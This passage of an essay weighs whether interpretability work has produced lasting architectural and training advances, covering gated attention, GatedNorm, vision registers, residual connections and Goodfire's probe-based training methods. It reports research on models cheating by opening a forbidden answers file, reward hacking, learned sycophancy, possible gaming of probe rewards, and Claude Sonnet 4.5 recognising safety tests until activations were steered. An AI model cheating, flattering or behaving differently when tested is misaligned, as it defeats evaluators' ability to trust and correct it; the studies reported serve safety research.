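But a 2023 paper on compressing models, which Qiu and colleagues name as their closest predecessor, had already used a diagnosis of network internals to justify gates. It traced extreme activations to attention heads that needed to do nothing, and added gates so that they could. OpenAI responded to the same diagnosis differently. Its open-weight gpt-oss models have a learned sink built into the softmax, so no real token has to act as one.

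Neither fix is specific to language or any other task. Both have remained in use as models have grown, at least in models whose designs are public. The NeurIPS committee expected wide adoption, and Qwen used the gate in Qwen3-Next. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Qwen kept the design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The largest Qwen3.5 model described in Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention* has 397 billion parameters, with 15 gated attention layers and 45 layers of a kind that uses less compute.

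### A fault that clipping made worse

Gating attention didn't remove all the extreme activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, reports another kind in four large models from Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In Qwen3-Next, for example, entry 1572 of nearly every token's vector was far larger than the rest, whatever the text.

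When the team capped these in a small model without gates, as an engineer might if they seemed like a defect, training collapsed at caps of 100 or lower. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked often and the result was slightly worse.

The large entries turned out to let the network shrink the other entries through normalisation. Before each layer, the network divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so it doesn't change. The vector (1, 1, 1, 9) has a root mean square of 4.6, so its first three entries become 0.22. The large entry isn't needed after that, and the network learns a very small multiplier to suppress it. In one model that multiplier fell as low as 0.004, while most multipliers were close to 1.

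This works the same way as the attention sink, but with a different normalisation step. If the explanation is right, a network that can scale a vector down directly should stop producing the outliers. The team added a small gate, called GatedNorm, after each normalisation. In the 2-billion-parameter test model, which already had gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell slightly from 1.957 to 1.951. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, average benchmark scores rose from 52.7 to 54.8. The model also degraded less when the team reduced its numbers to four bits.

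The explanation also accounted for an older experimental result. Most language models use a function called SwiGLU in part of each layer because it does better than a simpler function, GLU. The team reasoned that SwiGLU does better because it can produce much larger activations, and that this advantage should vanish in a network with gates. GLU's loss was 0.011 higher than SwiGLU's without gates and 0.003 lower with both kinds of gate.

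This is a stronger case for interpretability than gated attention is. Qiu and colleagues began with a strange pattern in trained networks, worked out its function, and tested that explanation by removing the parts it depended on. The obvious fix did harm, but the explanation led to one that worked. However, they had gated attention to copy, and they say they don't know why networks need this rescaling.

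The fix has worked at larger scale so far. The Qwen team built the same gate into the residual connections of its 125-billion-parameter model and reports that the full training run had no loss spikes. The team also changed its training algorithm, but a comparison that varied only the gate confirmed that the gate was a main source of the extra stability.

### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a few of these tokens, mostly in uniform parts of the background, had vectors far larger than the rest. They concluded that the network was reusing these tokens for internal computations. A patch of plain sky adds little information to what the neighbouring patches already contain, so the network loses little by overwriting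 it. But anyone who later uses the patch vectors to locate things in the image gets meaningless results at those points.

Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The network learns their starting values, uses them as working space and discards them at the end. They report that this removed the large vectors from the image patches entirely. It also set a new record for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, on tasks that need a prediction for every part of an image. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that four registers add less than 2% to the arithmetic and sixteen add about 6%.

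The gain is less striking for image classification, where *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes accuracy as maintained or even improved. That fits the diagnosis, since the fault spoiled information about particular places in the image, and a network can name a dog without knowing exactly where it is.

Later work has revised the account of what registers do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to an already trained model, without further training, to hold the large activations that certain neurons produce. Adding more than one made almost no difference. In a model trained with four registers, a single constructed token could reproduce most of their effect on the other tokens. So registers may mainly serve to hold large activations, which would make them closely related to attention sinks.

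Here inspection clearly came before the fix. The large tokens show up in the vectors inside the network, and a researcher who looked only at classification accuracy would have had little reason to suspect them. Language researchers had already used the same remedy, giving transformers extra trainable memory tokens. Darcet and colleagues contributed a reason to use them in vision.

Registers build no facts about images into a vision model. If anything, they remove the assumption that every token has to represent part of the image. They have also become a common component. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default. It also applies rotary position encoding to them, because when only the patches were rotated, the registers were biased towards some patches over others. Vision models are much smaller than language models, however. The small version of ViT-5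 has 22 million parameters, so registers have been tested at a smaller scale than Qwen's gates.

### Residual connections

The best-established change owed much less to looking inside networks. By 2015, engineers could stack dozens of layers in a vision network, but past a certain depth the results got worse. In a well-known comparison, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on, so the cause couldn't be overfitting.

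The deeper network should have been able to do at least as well. It could have copied the 20 layers and let the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. Gradient descent didn't find that solution, so a team at Microsoft made it easy to find by adding each block's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

F is the function that the block's layers compute. If a block should pass x through unchanged, its layers only have to make F zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce x exactly.

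Residual networks came from a problem that showed up in training error and an argument about what a deeper network could represent. The team examined the networks' internals to check its explanation. It found that gradients in the plain networks were of a healthy size, so the problem was not vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers. As the team had expected, layers in residual networks generally changed their input less than plain layers did. Another group had published a related design with gates, the highway network, earlier the same year. None of this required a theory of what any particular network had learned. Residual connections contain no domain knowledge, and they have spread from image recognition to nearly every large model. They have also lasted longer than most other design changes.

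The Qwen team's recent attempts to improve residual connections followed much the same course. The team replaced the single running sum with four parallel ones and added gates that control how much each layer reads from each. It chose this design by training many variants, and the final version raised average benchmark scores from 50.9 to 54.7 in a 25-billion-parameter model. The team then traced where each layer's input came from and found that one of the four branches had become a long-distance channel, which kept the first layer's output available to much deeper layers. Around the fifteenth layer, the first layer's share of the input to attention rose from 2% to about 14%. This finding about learned internals explained a design the team had already chosen.

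Inspection also misled the team once. The team noticed that two of the four branches usually dominated, so it tried to save memory traffic by having each layer read only those two. Loss and benchmark scores hardly changed in pre-training, but quality was clearly worse after post-training. The team dropped the idea, since the dominance of two branches didn't mean the other two were useless.

### What counts as interpretability

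The cases differ most in what their designers had in front of them when they made the change.

| Change | What prompted it | Assumption it builds in | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | The formula for attention scores | Distance matters, not place | Qwen's 125-billion-parameter model |
| Gated attention | Scores of more than 30 variants, after earlier work on activations | None about any task | Qwen models up to 397 billion parameters |
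| GatedNorm | Activations in trained networks | None about any task | Qwen's 125-billion-parameter model |
| Registers | Activations in trained networks | None about any task | ViT-5 and other vision models |
| Residual connections | Training error | None about any task | Nearly every large model |

Potts would count most or all of these as successes for interpretability. He grants that much of the analysis behind such advances was ad hoc and drew heavily on intuition and rough experiments, but says "it is still interpretability work". He also holds that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If all such analysis counts as interpretability, the claim that interpretability brings no lasting improvement is plainly false, but Potts's point becomes almost true by definition. Even comparing the training errors of a 20-layer and a 56-layer network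 is analysis of how networks behave, and an engineer can hardly improve a network without some such analysis.

If only mechanistic interpretability, meaning reverse-engineering circuits, counts, then none of the five changes qualifies, and the sceptics Potts answers can keep their view of the field's record. Potts could no longer use his main example as evidence for his colleagues' methods. His answer to the bitter lesson would still hold, because these designs aren't customised to any task.

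His oldest example shows that a proper interpretability tool doesn't guarantee a lasting result either. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing what the units in a vision network responded to, and used it to find a better classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made the filters in the early layers smaller, among other changes, but these were adjustments to one generation of networks, and later designs replaced them.

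A definition between the two seems more useful for judging spillover. It would count work in which people examine the activations or weights of trained networks, form an explanation of what they find, and test it. GatedNorm and registers meet this definition. Gated attention meets it in part, through the earlier paper on compression, while rotary encoding and residual connections don't. Even under this definition, Chan's claim that no such advance had persisted with scaling no longer holds, since GatedNorm is now used in a model with 125 billion parameters.

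The choice of definition also affects the worry about spillover, because anyone who credits the field with gated attention must also count it as spillover. Someone who excludes it can say that circuit research has done little to speed up AI, but loses the best evidence that studying internals is useful. It would be inconsistent to use the broad definition when arguing for funding and the narrow one when discussing risk.

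On the narrow definition, the reassurance also applies only to present methods. The improvements in this group came mostly from people who wanted better models and found quick, informal inspection sufficient. Safety researchers could have published none of their circuits without delaying most of these improvements. Potts hopes that interpretability will "supercharge" such developments. If he is right, more systematic tools would find faults that informal inspection misses. The fixes would rely on built-in domain knowledge as little as these did, so the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect the gains to fade.

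These improvements could also arrive quickly. The Qwen researchers published GatedNorm in January 2026, and by August their company had released a large model that used it. The company would have had the gate even if it had published nothing, but publication helped its competitors, who could read what the outliers were for and skip the failed attempts to clip them.

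## Findings about internals that guide training

Unlike gates and registers, which change a network's architecture, intentional design tries to control what a network learns from its training data. Goodfire says this approach puts the company on the right side of the bitter lesson. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in February 2026 in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire has a financial interest in the plan. Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that the company rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies and that investors valued it at $1.25 billion that same month. Goodfire's own researchers also ran most of the experiments that test the plan.

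### Learning the maths but not the pirate speech

McGrath gives the example of a text in which somebody does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Gradient descent raises the probability of every token in the text, including the pirate talk, and ordinary training has no setting for learning only the maths.

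To separate them, Goodfire runs the text through the model and records which features are active at each token, using a sparse autoencoder. It also computes the gradient g at the same place, a list of numbers that gives how much the loss would rise if each activation rose a little. Each feature then gets a score:

score = average over tokens of c × (d · g)

As before, d is the feature's pattern and c is its strength. The inner product d · g is calculated like an attention score. Suppose there are only two activations, and the maths feature has pattern (1, 0) and strength 3, while the pirate feature has pattern (0, 1) and strength 2. If the gradient g is (−0.4, −0.5), maths scores 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 and pirate speech scores 2 × −0.5 = −1.0. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training on this token pushes the model towards pirate speech nearly as hard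 as towards maths.

Software has already labelled each feature in plain language, so the result reads like a list of lessons. Goodfire's breakdown of the pirate text also included encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with either maths or pirates. If a user writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", a program can use that request to find the pirate entries and remove them from the update, or even reverse them, while keeping the maths. Goodfire admits that a company could handle this toy case by curating its data, but says that its own method needs no extra data and works on each example separately. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written constitution would review every example and decide what the network should learn from it.

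The essay says that algorithms for making this choice exist, but it doesn't specify one for the pirate text. It names gradient routing, patterning, preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning as inspirations. In gradient routing, engineers mask parts of the gradient to decide which parts of the network learn from which data (*Gradient Routing*, 2024).

### Why deleting the direction fails

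The most obvious algorithm is to project the pirate direction out of the gradient:

new g = g − (g · d) d

In the example, this turns (−0.4, −0.5) into (−0.4, 0), so the update no longer pushes along the pirate direction. Goodfire says this eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose the amount of pirate speech in the output is a + b, where a comes through the direction the researchers labelled and b comes through some other route. Matching the training text requires a total of 1, so the loss is (1 − a − b)². Without intervention, gradient descent raises both from zero until each is 0.5. Projection holds a at zero, but the slope of the loss with respect to b is then −2(1 − b), so training raises b until it reaches 1. The model ends up producing as much pirate speech as it would have without projection, but someone who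 checks only the labelled direction won't detect it. A large network has many layers and thousands of directions, so another route is nearly always available.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, every landbird stood on a land background and every waterbird on water, so the model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) was 51.6%. The researchers then added a penalty for relying on the direction that encoded the background. When they kept that direction fixed, accuracy rose, but the model began encoding the background in a different direction that the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction every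 50 steps during training raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

Their analysis of a simpler, linear model agrees with the toy calculation. The replacement grows faster when more of the task loss remains and when that loss is more closely tied to the concept. A penalty that keeps a useful concept out of the network therefore also maintains the pressure to bring it back.

Deleting the concept from the activations, instead of from the gradient, can fail in a subtler way. Fel and colleagues used a standard erasure method on the ninth layer of the same image model. A newly trained linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could then barely detect the background at that layer, scoring 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could read the background again. The method had removed the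 average difference between land and water pictures, but the activations still varied in different ways for the two kinds of picture, and the next layers converted that into a difference linear probes could detect.

### Supplying the trait so that training needn't

Preventative steering, a method from 2025, avoids the problem by adding a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removing it at deployment. During training, the vector supplies the trait found in the data. In the toy calculation, it contributes s = 1, so the loss (1 − s − a − b)² is 0 and training does not increase a or b. Once the vector is removed, the model produces no pirate speech. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the vector as a constant dose that takes the pressure off the weights. This is what Goodfire means when it advises against fighting gradient descent.

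Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, instead removes the unwanted concept's directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so the network has to fit the data without them. The removal stops at deployment. In the pirate example this looks no better than projection, since the data can't be fitted without pirate speech and the pressure on b remains. It should work better when the data allow another solution. For example, a network that can't use the background to sort birds can still reduce its loss by learning features of the birds themselves.

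Fel and colleagues tested related erasure methods and got results consistent with this, though none of their tests exactly replicates concept ablation fine-tuning. When they froze the image model's layers below the erasure, so that those layers couldn't re-encode anything, the erasure methods did nearly as well as training on balanced data. When all the layers were free to change and the erasure was in a middle layer, the erasure methods did worse than the penalties.

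Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested a version of preventative steering on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote 5% of the training data to teach the model an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence, excessive formality or a habit of mentioning goblins. Steering during the last stage of training substantially reduced the traits, by an amount that varied with the trait. Subtracting a trait score from the reward also reduced them substantially. Deleting the tokens that showed the trait from the data was less reliable for traits spread thinly over a whole answer.

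Bhalla and colleagues explain why such different methods have similar effects. When engineers train a model to earn a reward r while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.25, a flattering answer earns 2 and an equally correct plain one earns 1.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. If a probe scores the flattering answer 1 for flattery and the plain one 0, subtracting half of that score from the reward leaves both answers earning 1.5, so training doesn't change the odds. Steering the model toward flattery during training has the same effect, because a model that already flatters gains nothing from learning to.

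Engineers can also do this without looking inside the network. In inoculation prompting, they put an instruction such as "talk like a pirate" in front of the training text, so that the model can learn pirate speech as a response to the instruction, and they leave the instruction out after training. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using the method on its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, although it only partly protects against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. The method can also interfere with learning other traits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites an experiment in which inoculating a model against playfulness made it worse at learning empathy.

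In at least one case, knowledge of a model's internals worked where prompts and filters failed. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes markedly more sycophantic during a training stage in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fel and colleagues measured this by telling the model that its answer to a factual question was wrong and counting how often it gave way. A language model that judged the training pairs found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. The increase may be because a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected ones. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo seems to learn this difference without seeing a clear example of it.

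Data filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting reduced the sycophancy only about as well as a lower learning rate would have, at a similar cost in what the model learned. Preventative steering did better. What worked best was a penalty on

(∇s · v) × (z · v)

squared, where z is the activation, v is the direction for sycophancy, and ∇s measures how much the model's preference between two answers responds to each activation. The penalty is zero if the preference doesn't depend on sycophancy, or if the activation contains none. It kept sycophancy near its earlier level while the model gained nearly all the usual benefit on benchmarks, and it also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

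### A probe that supplies the reward

The February essay announced an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make fluently and confidently. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) chose this problem in *Features as Rewards* because a program can't check whether a biography is true as easily as it can check a sum. But even when a model states a false claim, its activations often carry information about whether the claim is true.

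One study used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find the claims and predict which ones Gemini would reject. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored its retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning used those scores as rewards.

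The model in training writes some text, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it, and the grading probes read the copy's activations. Changing its own activations therefore can't improve the trained model's grade unless its text also changes. A commenter in the discussion thread *ai 177 part 2 wish you were here* noted that the model could still find text that the probes wrongly grade highly, which is a risk with any learned reward. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this, but they trained for only 360 steps and say that more training could change the result.

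The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It sampled 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim and inserted the best into the answer before the model continued writing. Training alone made the model 10% less likely to hallucinate. Another 35 points came from the model making fewer false claims after a correction was inserted, and 13 points came from the corrected claims themselves. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the untrained model got a 24.9% reduction from the same effect of corrections on later claims. With the full set of monitoring probes, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31%, so training roughly doubled the reduction.

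The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the rest badly. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final test, so the test would not reveal any mistakes Gemini makes consistently, although the researchers audited its decisions by hand.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't just become evasive. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly moved. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on a test of general knowledge.

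When Gemma graded its own corrections in words, it chose much worse ones than the probes did, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 samples. So the probes detected information in the activations that the model couldn't report. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

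### Saying what to do and saying how to do it

Sutton's warning against building in human knowledge can hardly cover every statement of what a system should achieve, because reinforcement learning depends on people specifying goals through rewards. Even AlphaZero needed people to supply the rule that checkmate wins. That rule defines the goal of chess, whereas a built-in rule about how to use rooks well would specify how to play. The reward used to reduce hallucinations also sets a goal, without giving Gemma any facts or a method for finding them.

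One way to tell whether a training instruction states a goal or a solution is to ask whether a much more capable network would perform better by breaking it. A better chess program will often give up a rook for less than five pawns, so the rule that a rook is worth five pawns is a solution. An instruction not to invent biographies states a goal, because a better language model would gain nothing by inventing them. In the toy formula for loss, only instructions that state solutions produce a floor.

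A goal can still limit how much a model improves if people measure it badly. The probes were trained on Gemini's judgments, so they can't reward Gemma for being right where Gemini is wrong. Engineers can replace the probes when a better judge is available, which is easier than removing a fixed part from an architecture. Until they do, more computation will mostly train the model to satisfy the old probes.

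Several of the experiments fall between giving a network a goal and giving it a solution. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise the English springer, a breed of spaniel, by its tongue when the tongue is visible and otherwise by its ears. When they masked parts of the pictures, the classifier's answers changed in line with this rule. But the rule is about how to recognise a springer, much like the early vision researchers' ideas about how to recognise an arm, and a network with enough pictures would find better cues. The researchers used the rule only to demonstrate control and claimed no gain in accuracy.

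The X-ray experiment in the same paper is harder to classify. It concerned pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a drain into the chest. A classifier can learn to spot the drain and miss the disease. Telling it to ignore drains works as a goal, although it looks like a hint from a radiologist. The instruction discards evidence, since a patient with a drain is more likely to have had a collapsed lung, and it could lower the classifier's score on an ordinary hospital archive. It makes sense only because the classifier is meant for patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

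Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, go furthest towards choosing which solution a network learns. They trained a network to check whether brackets balance, a task for which several algorithms get every training example right. By reweighting the training data, they could select which algorithm the network learned. They also used this technique to make the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later. Training still sets the weights, but people have decided what the weights should compute. This does no harm if the chosen algorithm is the one that generalises, but otherwise the designers have built their mistake into the network through the training data.

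McGrath acknowledges this ambiguity. He describes a wide range of options between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand. Intentional design is meant to fall within that range. Its long-term aim is to specify complex computations and have training reliably produce them.

The claim that the method is on the "right side" of the bitter lesson holds for some uses and is doubtful for others. Goodfire argues that the method adds computation to the most general procedure in the field. The hallucination reward supports this, since the model improves by reinforcement learning and the engineers supply only a judge. The claim is weakest for the springer rule, and for the long-term aim if people choose the computations.

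Whether the method scales also depends on who chooses the features. The X-ray experiment gives a partly encouraging answer to Khurram Javed's question about the engineers' holiday. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each of 120 features with what it highlighted in the images, and scored how far that was something other than evidence of the disease. It picked out drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Penalties built from its choices matched or slightly beat training on balanced data, without any human labels for drains. The language model had learned the medical knowledge this required, and a better model would presumably choose better. In other cases people still had to make careful choices. With a frozen image model, one way of estimating the background direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, and another, using the same pictures, gave about 80%. Naomi Saphra of Boston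 University told Booth that the work "could be a breakthrough", but that its use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of interpreting a model's internal patterns.

### Which results make a model more capable

Most of the published successes change how a model behaves without making it better at the underlying task.

| Experiment | Result | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
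| Sycophancy in OLMo | Stays near its level before the preference training | None beyond ordinary training |
| Cheating on maths puzzles | Falls from nearly every time to almost never | None; honest performance stays the same |
| Hallucinations in Gemma | Down 10% from training alone, 58% with the whole system | Small; benchmark scores hardly change |
| Birds on the wrong background | Worst-group accuracy up from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7% | Real, on a test built around one shortcut |
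| X-rays of collapsed lungs | Worst-group accuracy up from 33.3% to about 56% | Real, but measured on 25 patients per group |

In the cheating experiment Booth describes, models were given a file with the answers and told not to open it. For some of them, a probe lowered the reward when it detected cheating. When the models moved on to chess puzzles, those trained without this penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and those trained with it less than 1%. A model that stops cheating scores worse on a test that rewards cheating, but the change matters commercially because customers pay for work that is actually done.

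The technique improved accuracy on birds and X-rays. However, the researchers created the problem by leaving every counterexample out of the training data, and balanced data would have solved it in both cases. The technique would add to what AI can do where balanced data don't exist, as may often be true in medicine.

The cheap reward from probes is the most likely source of larger gains. Reinforcement learning has worked best in areas such as maths and code, where a program can check the answer. If probes can grade work that no program can check, engineers can apply this general method to tasks it couldn't handle before. Grading would cost roughly a ninetieth of what an outside judge costs, though that figure leaves out the rest of training and the cost of having Gemini label the examples for the probes. The approach isn't specific to hallucinations, and Prasad and colleagues suggest trying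 it on long-winded code and reasoning.

So far, this work has been done only at small scale. Booth says the models in Goodfire's November tests were about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, two of Goodfire's founders say the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. Goodfire also says that it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence and wants to speed up alignment. But the February essay predicts that intentional design will let models learn from far fewer examples and bring "a dramatically better return to scale" from the same computation. If that's right, the companies that rent Goodfire's tools will get more capable models by using them.

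## Whether the essay says trained networks cannot be understood

Copying a circuit, adding a gate and rewarding a model with a probe all require someone to understand part of a trained network first. In one passage of his essay, Sutton seems to doubt that anyone should try. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says "we should stop trying to find simple ways to think about" them. If he means that nobody will ever find a simple way, interpretability has little to offer designers or safety researchers.

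### Two readings of one passage

On a narrow reading, Sutton tells designers not to build simple theories of space, objects or other agents into their systems. On a broad reading, he also claims that the contents of minds, including artificial ones, have no simple description and that looking for one is therefore a waste of time.

The sentences that follow favour the narrow reading. Sutton next says that such things "are not what should be built in", and recommends building in the meta-methods instead. His examples are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which are things a mind knows about, and he places them in the "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world". The chess, Go, speech and vision researchers in his four histories were all trying to build systems, not to study finished ones.

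Sutton's wording supports the broad reading. He wrote "find" and "think about" where someone concerned only with design could have written "build in", and "irredeemably" suggests that no better theory will make minds simple to describe. His argument also needs something like the broad claim. If the contents of a mind had a short and accurate description, a designer could build it in and lose nothing, as physicists seem to do with the symmetries of lattice field theory.

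But Sutton is describing the world when he writes of "endless" complexity, and he says only that learning methods find "good approximations" of it. A network with a fixed number of weights is finite, however large. The phrase "simple ways" also leaves room for complicated ways to understand a network, and for simple accounts of some of its parts. So the narrow reading better captures what Sutton meant, and even on the broad reading, he doesn't say that networks can't be understood. Soares doesn't take the lesson to mean that either.

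Whether the broad claim is true is a separate matter, and people have argued for it without relying on Sutton.

### The case from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare neural networks to the weather, living things and human minds. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. In such systems, a huge number of parts interact weakly, and the interesting patterns appear only at a higher level. They think this complexity also makes networks powerful. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

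Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. That is smaller by a factor of a billion or more. If a model could be compressed that much, they say, it could probably be far smaller to begin with. A shorter account has to leave things out, and they think it will leave out the rare cases, where simple rules fail and many of the dangers lie.

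This argument is convincing about a complete explanation that could replace the model, such as the C program Bushnaq imagines, which would be much longer than a paragraph. But most explanations answer a narrower question. Someone who learns that a model refused a request because it took the word "kill" literally has learned something true and useful in one sentence, even though they couldn't rebuild the model from it. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because someone with many short explanations still doesn't know which situations those explanations fail to cover.

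Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed in a 2020 test when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does a single task. The parts the team identified did worse when it slightly changed the task's format, so they can't have been the whole mechanism.

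They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh if GatedNorm and registers count as interpretability, though neither came from the circuit research they have in mind. Their own alternative, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. Representing honesty as a single direction is a very simple way to think about a network's contents, so they don't accept the broad claim in full. They expect simplicity in these patterns but not in neurons and circuits.

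### Systems with no shortcut

A second argument concerns prediction. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years because a formula skips the steps in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists, so the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that ecosystems are often irreducible, and that an AGI acting in the world will plausibly be irreducible for the same reasons. Its internal data would then provide no shortcut for predicting its behaviour.

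The post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a cautionary example of failure. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it. Potts is more optimistic, observing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study undaunted. The advantage is real, but determinism doesn't help with irreducibility, because a system that follows simple, fully known rules can still have no shortcut for predicting its behavior.

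A reader named Erik gave a better reply in a comment on the post. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. An easily obtained fact about a network's internals might support a similar coarse prediction about an AGI, for example that it behaves differently when it detects a test. The post also allows for coarse predictions, but suggests they will come from theories such as game theory and be limited in scope.

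The argument also doesn't apply to explaining behaviour after it happens. The ecologists whose work the post relies on write that the behaviour of complex systems "can often be readily deconstructed and explained in hindsight". Much interpretability work is of this kind, as when a model does something strange and people want to know whether it was confused or dishonest. Irreducibility is a much more serious obstacle to guaranteeing how a model will behave in situations where nobody has yet run it.

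### The DeepMind team's change of plan

Some of the best evidence for the complexity case comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wanted that case to be wrong. Early in his career, he studied the weights of a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. He found that it used Fourier transforms, a method for breaking things into waves, which nobody had taught it. He thought researchers might be able to explain everything important in larger models too. He has since told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well", because the models are too messy. He no longer expects interpretability to prove that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect any other method to either.

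In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example of what had worked instead. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour and found none, because the model had recognised the tests. Researchers then recorded its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference between the two while the model ran. The model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could assess it properly. Nanda said that years of work on reverse-engineering networks had contributed nothing to this.

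Nanda's team now chooses a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tests ideas on that task. The team no longer aims for complete understanding, but Nanda doesn't think it has given up on understanding networks. He describes the change as trading a low chance of an enormous success for a high chance of a medium one. Sparse autoencoders, probes and the subtraction trick all use a network's internals, and he thinks partial knowledge of internals has already been useful for safety.

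### A small workspace in a large model

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that large models contain a compact structure that nobody built in. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that make a model likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and here it is

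J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the list of activations at some middle layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. Each entry of J is the amount by which one number in the last layer would rise, on average, if one number in the middle layer rose slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 stretches of text, so that the result reflects what an activation generally disposes the model to say. They then multiplied J by h and converted the result into a score for every token, as the model does at its last layer.

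Suppose the middle layer has only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The J-lens vector for "spider" is then (3, −1). Without normalisation, an activation of (2, 1) gives "spider" a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector and left the rest of the activation alone, the model answered "6". Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together, which suggests that several parts of the network use the same representation.

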